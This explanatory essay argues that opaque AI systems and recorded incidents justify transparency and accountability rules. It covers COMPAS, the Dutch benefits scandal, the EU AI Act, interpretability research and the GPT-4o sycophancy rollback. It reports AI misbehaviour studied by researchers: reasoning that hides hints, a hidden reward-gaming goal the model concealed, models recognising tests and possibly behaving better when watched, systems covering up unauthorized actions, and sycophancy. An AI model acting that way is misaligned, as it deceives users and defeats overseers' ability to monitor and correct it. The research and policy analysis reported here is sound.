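# Opaque AI systems and recorded AI incidents as reasons for transparency and accountability rules

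## The argument and the terms it depends on

Transparency and accountability rules for artificial intelligence are laws and standards that require the organisations behind AI systems to disclose information about them, give reasons for the systems' decisions, and keep people able to intervene. The usual case for these rules starts from the observations that nobody can fully explain why a modern AI model gives a particular output, not even the people who built it, and that AI systems have already harmed people, in cases that journalists, courts and researchers have recorded. The European Commission, which proposed the European Union's AI Act, connects these concerns on its page about the law. It says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office treated someone unfairly.

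Getting from there to a law takes more steps than that, and people who share the conclusion do not always lean on the same ones. Spelled out, the argument has six claims:

1. People cannot fully recover the reasons for a model's outputs.
2. Testing before release therefore misses some failures.
3. Such failures have happened, and they have harmed people.
4. Opacity kept people from foreseeing those failures, finding them or contesting them.
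5. Disclosure and human intervention would reduce the harm.
6. Developers will not supply enough of either unprompted.

The "therefore" is weaker than it looks, because testers also miss failures in ordinary software, where nobody can try every input. Understanding the model would add some way to predict its behaviour on the inputs nobody tried. The claim that harm has happened is the easiest to establish, but on its own it shows only that AI systems fail, as bridges and medicines also do. The argument depends mostly on the claim that opacity hindered people. If an employer knew that its hiring tool was faulty and used it anyway, a better understanding of how the tool worked would not have protected the applicants.

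The claim about developers' unprompted behaviour is what makes this an argument for law and not only for good practice. Developers have some reason to be open, since customers avoid products they distrust, but they can also gain by hiding things. The legal scholar Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, recalls that Volkswagen wrote code to cheat regulators' emissions tests, and that Uber built a version of its app to hinder people whose behaviour suggested they worked for regulators. Neither trick depended on a model too complicated to understand, so part of the case for disclosure would remain even if researchers could fully understand every model.

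### Written programs and trained models

In a program written line by line, a programmer states each rule. Software that decides benefit claims, for example, might refuse anyone whose savings exceed a set limit. When it refuses someone, another programmer can find the line responsible and judge whether the limit was right. A long program may take months to read, but its code contains the reasons for its decisions.

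A trained model is made differently. Its developers choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers (billions, in the model behind a chatbot), feed it examples, and run a procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers so that the outputs fit the examples better. The finished model consists of these numbers. Nobody chose them one by one, and usually no single number stands for a rule like the savings limit. The developers can inspect every number and every multiplication and still be unable to explain an output in terms that a person could use or dispute. People call such a model a black box because they can see what goes in and what comes out, but cannot see or understand what happens in between. Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal activity, have explained some of what happens there but not all of it.

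Chesterman gives the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its own programmers could not explain. Amazon had a worse outcome with a system for screening job applicants. The company trained it on ten years of data and shut it down when programmers discovered that it had learned to rate women's applications below men's. Even when nobody can read a model's workings, its outputs may still reveal a fault like this one, provided that someone has access to enough of them and thinks to look.

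### Developers, deployers and affected persons

In February 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Before sentencing, the court ordered a report from COMPAS, software that rates a defendant's likelihood of committing further crimes on a scale from one to ten. The judge cited the scores in justifying a six-year prison sentence. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the software had produced the scores, because its maker, Equivant, treats the formula as a trade secret.

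Equivant was the developer here, the court was the deployer, and Loomis was the affected person. The AI Act uses the term "provider" for a developer, defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is defined there as a body that uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The article mentions affected persons but doesn't define them; in the ordinary sense, they are the people a system makes decisions about or harms, whether or not they use it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both developer and deployer, and the applicants it rejects are affected persons, who typically know the least about the system.

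### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how it works or the reasons for its outputs. Opacity therefore depends on the person. Equivant's staff could read the COMPAS formula, for example, but Loomis could not. In a 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity by their cause.

One form of opacity is technical complexity, where the workings of a trained model do not fit human reasoning even for experts with full access, as with AlphaGo's moves. Another is lack of expertise, where an expert could follow the system but the person concerned cannot. The COMPAS score for violent reoffending is an example. According to the company's manual, an equation combines a few facts about a defendant: past violence, past failures to comply, schooling, current age and age at first arrest. A statistician with the weights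 could work through the equation, but most defendants would learn little from it. The remaining form is deliberate secrecy, which kept Loomis from seeing how his score was calculated because the company withheld the formula from everyone.

Chesterman uses a similar division with confusingly different labels: "complex" opacity for what Burrell traces to lack of expertise, and "natural" opacity for Burrell's technical complexity. Chesterman also gives a remedy for each form. A court can order a company to hand over a secret, and judges have long called experts to interpret difficult material. Neither is enough for a naturally opaque model, so lawmakers need new kinds of explanation, or they must accept that some decisions will go unexplained or keep machines out of those decisions altogether. Confusing the forms therefore tends to lead to the wrong remedy. For instance, publishing the numbers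 inside a large model ends the secrecy but does not make the model less complex.

### What opacity does to decisions

The same article divides the harm into inferior, impermissible and illegitimate decisions.

Inferior decisions are those that are worse than they needed to be. Opacity hides patchy data and incompetence, and it prevents scrutiny that might have improved the result. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, makes this worse. So does the desire to avoid blame. Chesterman cites a survey of Canadian lawyers and judges, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable but favoured them partly because the tools made them less likely to be blamed themselves.

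A decision is impermissible if it rests on grounds that the law or morality rules out, even if those grounds predict well. Nobody would let a judge give longer sentences to people of one race because a statistical model recommended it, but an opaque system can do something similar unnoticed. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly in nearly two-thirds of cases, but that among people who did not reoffend, African Americans were almost twice as likely as whites to have been labelled "high risk". Critics replied that the reporters had oversimplified and reported results selectively, and that such tools still outperformed the judgement of professionals, who are also biased. Both sides could argue about this without seeing the formula because they had scores and outcomes for many defendants.

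Loomis, who had only his own case to point to, objected on appeal that COMPAS took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that he had not shown that gender played a part in his sentence, though it had observed that the secrecy of the formula left some uncertainty about how the software used gender. Chesterman adds in *AI's “Black Box” Problem* that the court required a written warning about the software's secrecy and limited accuracy whenever judges use it in future.

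A decision can be correct and still be illegitimate. A court's authority depends on giving reasons that the parties and the public can follow and that a higher court can review. Doctors, by contrast, prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work even when nobody understands how. One objection is that juries give no reasons either. Chesterman answers that a judge guides the jury and can often set aside a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached. Better accuracy would reduce inferior decisions, but if the lack of reasons is itself the wrong, no improvement in COMPAS's predictions would have met Loomis's complaint.

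### Transparency, explanation, accountability and human intervention

A Dutch scandal shows why these terms should be kept distinct, though people often use them interchangeably. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) recounts how tax authorities in the Netherlands relied on a learning algorithm when assessing claims for childcare benefits. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children were taken into foster care. When victims challenged the system, officials replied that they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly defended decisions on the grounds that "the algorithm said so".

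Transparency means making information about a system, how it was built or its results available to people outside the team that built it. In the Dutch case, it might have let a journalist or a member of parliament see whom the algorithm was flagging. An explanation is narrower. It is an account of why the system gave one particular output, such as flagging a certain family. Accountability is an arrangement in which someone must answer for a system's effects to a body that can impose consequences, such as a court or a parliament. Human intervention is a person's informed and effective power to check, change or stop what the system does. An official who could not see the inputs did not have that power, whatever their formal role. Chesterman reports that under European guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, routine approval of a machine's output is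 likewise only token involvement, and a real reviewer needs authority, competence and access to all the relevant data.

Busuioc and colleagues worry most about explanation replacing transparency. Disclosure lets outsiders see documents or data more or less directly, whereas the organisation under scrutiny chooses what to tell in an explanation, and often nobody outside can check it. A developer can therefore offer explanations while keeping the system closed to inspection. Busuioc and colleagues concede that raw disclosure is harder for ordinary people to use, but argue that lawyers, academics, journalists and campaigners can read it on the public's behalf.

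They also hold that when disclosure changes nothing, accountability has failed, not transparency. This keeps the two concepts separate, but it also means that no disappointing result could count against transparency. A lawmaker deciding what to require still has to ask whether anyone will act on the information.

### Where the argument came from

*The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015), a law professor's book about finance and the internet, did much to popularize the phrase "black box" in this debate. Pasquale accused powerful firms of abusing secrecy for profit, and was chiefly concerned with secrecy that firms had chosen. He compared the public to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows cast by people they cannot observe. He treated transparency as a first step, and argued that the key decisions of important firms must also be fair and open to criticism.

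The appeal to recorded harm draws on a different source, the accident files of commercial aviation. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that even well-intentioned developers fail to imagine what can go wrong once a system is in use, and that without a shared record of failures, companies repeat one another's mistakes. Aviation had such a record, and its deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor credits record-keeping with part of that fall, but better equipment and training also contributed, so the figure does not measure the effect of record-keeping alone. The resulting AI Incident Database opened with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) counts it as one of two prominent AI incident databases that editors actively maintain.

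AI incident records are only loosely analogous to aviation records. Aviation records combine flight data with expert investigations, whereas McGregor's database collects reports published by others. Its entry on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes combined 18 reports, and people still disagreed about how far technology or human error was to blame. The term "incident" also has different meanings in the two fields. In aviation, it means an event that substantially raised the risk of an accident. In AI policy, it usually means an event in which a system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. An event that could have led to harm but did not is usually called a near miss, though record keepers differ on how they separate the two.

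### The EU AI Act

The most extensive attempt to turn this argument into law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans some practices and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page gives chatbots and deep fakes as examples of systems that call for transparency. The main aim for these systems is that people know they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content. Most other systems carry minimal risk and few or no duties. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, according to their capability.

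A system can count as high-risk in either of two ways. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A European court that wanted to use a tool like COMPAS would immediately have to consider whether it was high-risk.

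Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lawmakers moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The main dates are now these:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on general-purpose models |
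| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans covering AI-generated non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products under Annex I |

The lawmakers kept the underlying argument. The amending law still names unpredictable model behaviour and a lack of transparency among the risks inherent to AI systems. Their stated reason for delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Developers who follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the law, so missing standards leave them unsure whether they comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August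 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Under the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is also exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

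## Why the reasons for a model's output are hard to recover

The people who built a large language model know the training details that companies often withhold from outsiders, but they still cannot explain most of what it does. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, write of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally" on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's website for interpretability research.

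### From a prompt to the next word

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They looked closely at how it completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly finishes with "Austin".

First, software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, often thousands, called an embedding. Training determines these numbers, and tokens that people use in similar ways tend to get similar lists.

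The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the list for the last word, "is", can include information from "capital" and "Dallas". The other part processes each position separately, using many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. If it receives 2, −1 and 3 and its weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.4, the total is 1 − 1 + 1.2, and it passes on 1.2. If the last weight were −0.2, the total would be −0.6 and it would pass on zero.

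After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to give every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that there were only three tokens, with made-up scores of 5 for "Austin", 3 for "Houston" and 1 for "Dallas". Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, so "Austin" gets a probability of 86.7%, "Houston" 11.7% and "Dallas" 1.6%. Software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again to get the next.

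Anyone with the weights could repeat all of this arithmetic, but they could not tell from the billions of multiplications alone whether the model first identified Texas and then its capital, or had only learned an association between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

### Why the weights don't give a reason

Weights can be informative in a simpler system, like the COMPAS equation for violent reoffending. Its inputs are a few facts that people chose and named, such as age at first arrest, so each weight shows how much a known fact counts. In the middle layers of a language model, a weight instead multiplies the output of another neuron, and nobody decided what that neuron would respond to.

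Lindsey and colleagues report that most neurons are "polysemantic", which means that a single neuron does many seemingly unrelated jobs. If one neuron responded only to Texas and another only to rhymes, researchers could label each neuron by what activates it and then read the weights between them. Polysemantic neurons are hard to label this way. Researchers think they arise partly because of superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot use a separate neuron for each concept.

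A toy example shows how three concepts can fit into two units. Each concept has its own pattern of values across both units (which, for simplicity, can go below zero here):

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Invoice | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each unit's current value by the matching value in that concept's pattern and adds the two products. When the units hold the rhyme pattern, the check for rhyme gives about 1 and the checks for Texas and invoice both give about −0.5. A neuron that replaces negative totals with zero therefore leaves only the signal for rhyme. If Texas and rhyme occur together, the values add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and both checks give about 0.5, which is weaker but still usable. The scheme works well when few concepts are present at once, as in most text.

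However, the first unit alone is not always enough to identify the concept. It takes part in representing all three, and a value of −0.5 could mean rhyme or invoice. A real model represents far more concepts in a similar way across a great many units, and its developers do not have such a table.

### How researchers look inside

Lindsey and colleagues tried to reconstruct something like that table. They trained a "replacement model" with 30 million artificial units, called features, to imitate the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a word or a plan for the end of a sentence. The researchers labelled features by reading text that activated them. For a given prompt, they calculated which features had strengthened or weakened which others, removed the minor connections, and drew the rest as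 a diagram called an attribution graph.

On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin. So the model used both an intermediate step through Texas and a shortcut, which could not be distinguished from the raw arithmetic alone.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, the team had to check it against the original. When they suppressed the Texas features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated features for California, the model completed the sentence with "Sacramento", as the graph predicted. This is much better evidence for the graph than its plausibility alone.

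Sometimes the researchers used the method and found that their own guesses were wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes how they set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes. They gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also took 25 random poems and activated features for a word they had chosen, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at, and they could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or their tools had missed the planning.

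Researchers can use the same methods to trace some errors to causes that the output itself does not reveal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead the model to decline a question for lack of information are active by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress them, so the model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines those about an unknown Michael Batkin. When the team artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model consistently made up the claim that Batkin plays chess. The model can also make up answers without any intervention if it recognizes a name but has no other information about the person.

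### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good way to test a model's account of how it works, because the method schools teach is well known. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 without letting it write out any steps. To find out what the model's features did, they recorded the features' activity on 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

The model took two routes at the same time. One combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. The model seems to have memorised such facts, as people memorise an addition table. Together, the two results give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

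The team then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but when the researchers traced how the model produced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two routes as before, not the method it had described.

They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to describe addition by imitating people's written explanations, which mention carrying the one. It learned to add during training, with no such description to copy, and developed its own method. Nothing forced the description to match the method. The example is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on explanations because the mismatch can arise without the model hiding anything. A person who checked the reply would find no mistake in it.

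The model also used the features for last digits in tasks that do not look like addition. One of them was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's founding ended in 9, so adding 36 gave a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A user who asked why the model had given 1995 would be unlikely to learn that it had used a feature for addition.

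### How much these methods account for

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work, and they chose which cases to publish, so the estimate does not measure how much of the model's behaviour they explained. The gaps between the replacement model and the original appear in the graphs as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

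The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it does not explain why the model moves information from one part of the text rather than another. When the team asked the model for the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial step seemed to work by changing where the model attended, so the graph could not show that step.

The effort required is another limit. In 2025 a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, while models were already writing thousands of words of reasoning before answering. Lindsey and colleagues warned against relying on the method for safety audits because it was quite likely to miss the computation that mattered.

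Since then, two leading interpretability teams have stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of detail.

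Lindsey's reasons concern urgency more than a failure of the earlier research. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators wanted to know why. Anthropic was also worried that a model's outputs and written reasoning would reveal less as more of its thinking happened internally. Checks on internal activity could make up for some of that loss, even without a full account of the mechanism.

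In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description in ordinary language, and the other tries to recover the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, which discourages descriptions that leave out something important. The team used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated a belief that it was being tested, though it had written nothing to that effect.

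People can read these descriptions directly, a great advantage over a graph with hundreds of parts. But a model writes them, and its training does not directly reward truthful or even understandable descriptions. In principle, the two copies could pass information to each other through wording that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods. They also report that AI auditors with the tool were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

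Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that an improved version more reliably recovered the intermediate steps a model had used, though they present this as an early result. Reading out "Texas" on the Dallas prompt would help an investigator, but it would not show how the model got from Texas to Austin.

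No developer can give a complete explanation of a large model's outputs, so no developer could comply with a law that required one. A law could reasonably require less, such as evidence on whether a model's internal activity contradicts what it writes.

### Asking the model

It would be much easier to ask the model for its reasons, or to read the visible reasoning it writes before answering. The addition example is a reason for caution about asking, because there the model explained itself after it had answered. Visible reasoning could be better evidence, because it comes before the answer and can contribute to it, as written working helps a student.

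A model's written steps only sometimes match how it reached its answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, its written steps matched its internal activity, which included the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but Anthropic found no trace of one. When the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it, choosing intermediate steps that led there, so its response looked like an independent check of the user's answer.

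In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's visible reasoning mentions such influences. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers, or a line of hidden data that contained the answer. They kept the cases where adding the hint switched the model to the hinted answer, since the hint had probably caused the change, and checked whether the visible reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not just due to brevity.

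These figures come from models of early 2025, and a model can easily use a hint without writing it down. But on a long task, a model may be unable to solve the problem without working through it in text. Some of the important steps then have to appear there, and a person or another AI system can check them for signs of trouble. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended more research and investment in this kind of monitoring for models that "think" in human language. They also accepted that it would miss some misbehaviour, and warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

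If a model writes that it intends to break a rule, that is a good reason to investigate, but the hint experiments show why the absence of suspicious text is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of pleasing the automated judges used in training by exploiting their biases. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when people asked. Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless found a feature for these biases inside the model. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of 100 cases when they presented the same text outside a conversation. The feature was easier to find because Anthropic had trained the goal into the model and knew what to look for.

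### Why visible reasoning is becoming less useful

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

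One of these properties is a model's need to write things down. The researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working, then rated the hardest problems they solved by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems worth about 40 minutes of a student's time, while no model tested before it had got beyond about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took. GPT-6 Astra could therefore do considerably more than the earlier models without leaving any text for a person to check, though the results do not show that it leaves out steps in ordinary use.

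The institute also found that recent models have more control over what their reasoning shows when instructed to exercise it, though they are less able to sustain this over very long texts. It has no figures for how often this happens in real use. According to 凤凰网科技, developers see a similar trend in their own models, with Google DeepMind acknowledging that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors and OpenAI reporting a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

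Ordinary progress in AI seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without visible text when their initial training has made them better at predicting the next word. Some design changes have the same effect. Later training by trial and reward, or on text that other models wrote, can give a model more control over its visible reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their visible reasoning. If so, a developer could unintentionally make visible reasoning less informative by building a better model.

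A change in design could also remove the visible reasoning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) reports interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether future models would reason entirely in internal numbers that people cannot read. A rule requiring developers to record visible reasoning would achieve little if their models stopped producing it. The institute considers monitoring useful for now, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

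### Testing from the outside

People can learn a lot about a system without seeing inside it or getting an explanation from it. ProPublica's reporters, for example, found the racial difference in COMPAS's errors using only scores and outcomes. Testers can also change one detail of a case and keep the rest the same. If a hiring model rates an application lower when a man's name is replaced with a woman's, the name affected the rating, however the model computed it. Some methods for explaining credit decisions rely on such comparisons.

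Tests can also put an upper limit on a system's failure rate. Suppose testers pick 300 cases at random from those the system will meet in use, and it handles all of them correctly. If it failed in 1% of cases, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But a system with a rate just below 1% would still fail almost 10,000 times in a million decisions. Knowledge of the mechanism would help most in predicting which cases would fail, because the test result doesn't show this.

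The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. This is a safe assumption for a fixed scoring formula, which always gives the same score for the same inputs. But AISI notes that advanced language models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

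A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. But if it does behave better when it suspects a test, running more tests will not stop them from understating how often it misbehaves. For example, a model might misbehave in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 2% when it does not. If it suspects 96% of tests, testers will measure a rate of about 0.18%, however many they run. If it hardly ever suspects a test in ordinary use, the rate there will be close to 2%. Testers could try to exclude the runs in which the model was suspicious, but the examination of Claude Opus 4.6 found suspicion that the model had not put into words.

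An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, and no line of code shows where it does so. By contrast, Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to cheat emissions tests, and investigators could look for that code.

Experts disagree about how much staged tests can still establish about a model's intentions. AISI found that current ways of overseeing AI systems, including testing, largely work well for today's models, but it is concerned that they depend on properties future models may not share, such as a limited ability to game evaluations. Outside testing can show that a model is able to do something, since one success is enough, and it can expose a bias in a simple scoring system. It is weakest as proof that a capable model will never do something harmful.

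### Human reasons are opaque too

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that critics often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. Juries, doctors and loan officers all make serious decisions, though they cannot inspect their own brains. When a judge explains a sentence, people accept an explanation in terms of facts, beliefs and aims, and don't expect an account of the judge's brain activity. Even that explanation may be a rationalisation, because people are often wrong about what influenced them. On this view, an AI system should give the kind of reasons that people give, and demanding a full account of its workings is a double standard.

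The addition example supports the objection less than it first seems to. An adult who knows at a glance that 36 and 59 make 95 might also mention carrying the one when asked. If a mismatch between method and explanation ruled out Claude, it would rule out many people too.

One reply is that people have much more experience with other people. They know that a tired judge may be harsh and a loan officer may favour a friend, and courts and employers have rules to guard against this. A model may reach its answers in ways no person would, so experience of human error is a poor guide to where it will fail. This reply is weaker for a system with a long, well-studied record, because people can learn its typical mistakes as they learned those of humans.

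Another reply is that a judge's stated reason has some value even if the judge's real motive was different. By giving a reason, the judge takes responsibility for it, gives a higher court something to review, and leads people to expect the same treatment in the next similar case. A model can write the same reason, but nobody answers for it unless the law makes a developer or deployer responsible. This supports rules about who must answer for decisions more than it supports rules about interpretability.

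A faulty model can also affect more people than a prejudiced loan officer can. The officer affects the applicants at one desk, and a colleague may decide differently. If many banks use the same model, a hidden fault can affect all of their applicants in the same way. It is reasonable to check the model more carefully before using it, just as inspectors check an aircraft design more carefully than a single repair.

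Researchers can test a model in ways they could not test a judge. They can copy it, run it a thousand times on the same case with one fact changed, record every number it computes, and suppress a feature to see whether the decision changes. Zerilli and colleagues are right that nobody should demand a perfect explanation from a machine when no person could give one. But when better evidence about a model is available with reasonable effort, it should be collected, even if people could not supply the same evidence about their own decisions.

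The objection is strongest when a model would replace a particular human decision-maker. If loan officers reject good applicants more often than a model does, and their stated reasons are mostly rationalisations, then keeping the officers because the model is opaque would harm applicants and give them little real explanation. Someone would have to measure the error rates of both the officers and the model before making that choice.

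## How opacity makes errors harder to foresee, find and contest

A fault in an AI system is best dealt with before release, if the developer foresees it. Otherwise someone has to find it in use, the people affected need a way to contest the results, and the organisation responsible has to correct the fault. Opacity, which may come from complexity or secrecy, can hinder any of these stages. One way to judge how much it mattered is to ask whether a legible system, one that people could read like an ordinary program, would have prevented or shortened the harm.

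### Foreseeing: the ChatGPT update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Neither account estimates how many people the update harmed.

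The cause was in the later part of training, when OpenAI has the model write responses to a prompt and rates them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

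A made-up example shows how changes that each look harmless can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals. The main signal starts with 80% of the weight, and each of three changes reduces its share by 12 percentage points.

| Changes made | Weight of main signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
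|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| One | 68% | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| All three | 44% | 0.69 | 0.72 |

A team that tested each change separately would approve all of them, but a model trained with all the changes combined would learn to flatter. The real update was harder to predict than this example because some of its changes involved memory and fresher data, whose effects aren't easily expressed as a percentage. Even afterwards, OpenAI offered its explanation only as an early assessment.

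Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Their approval was poor evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

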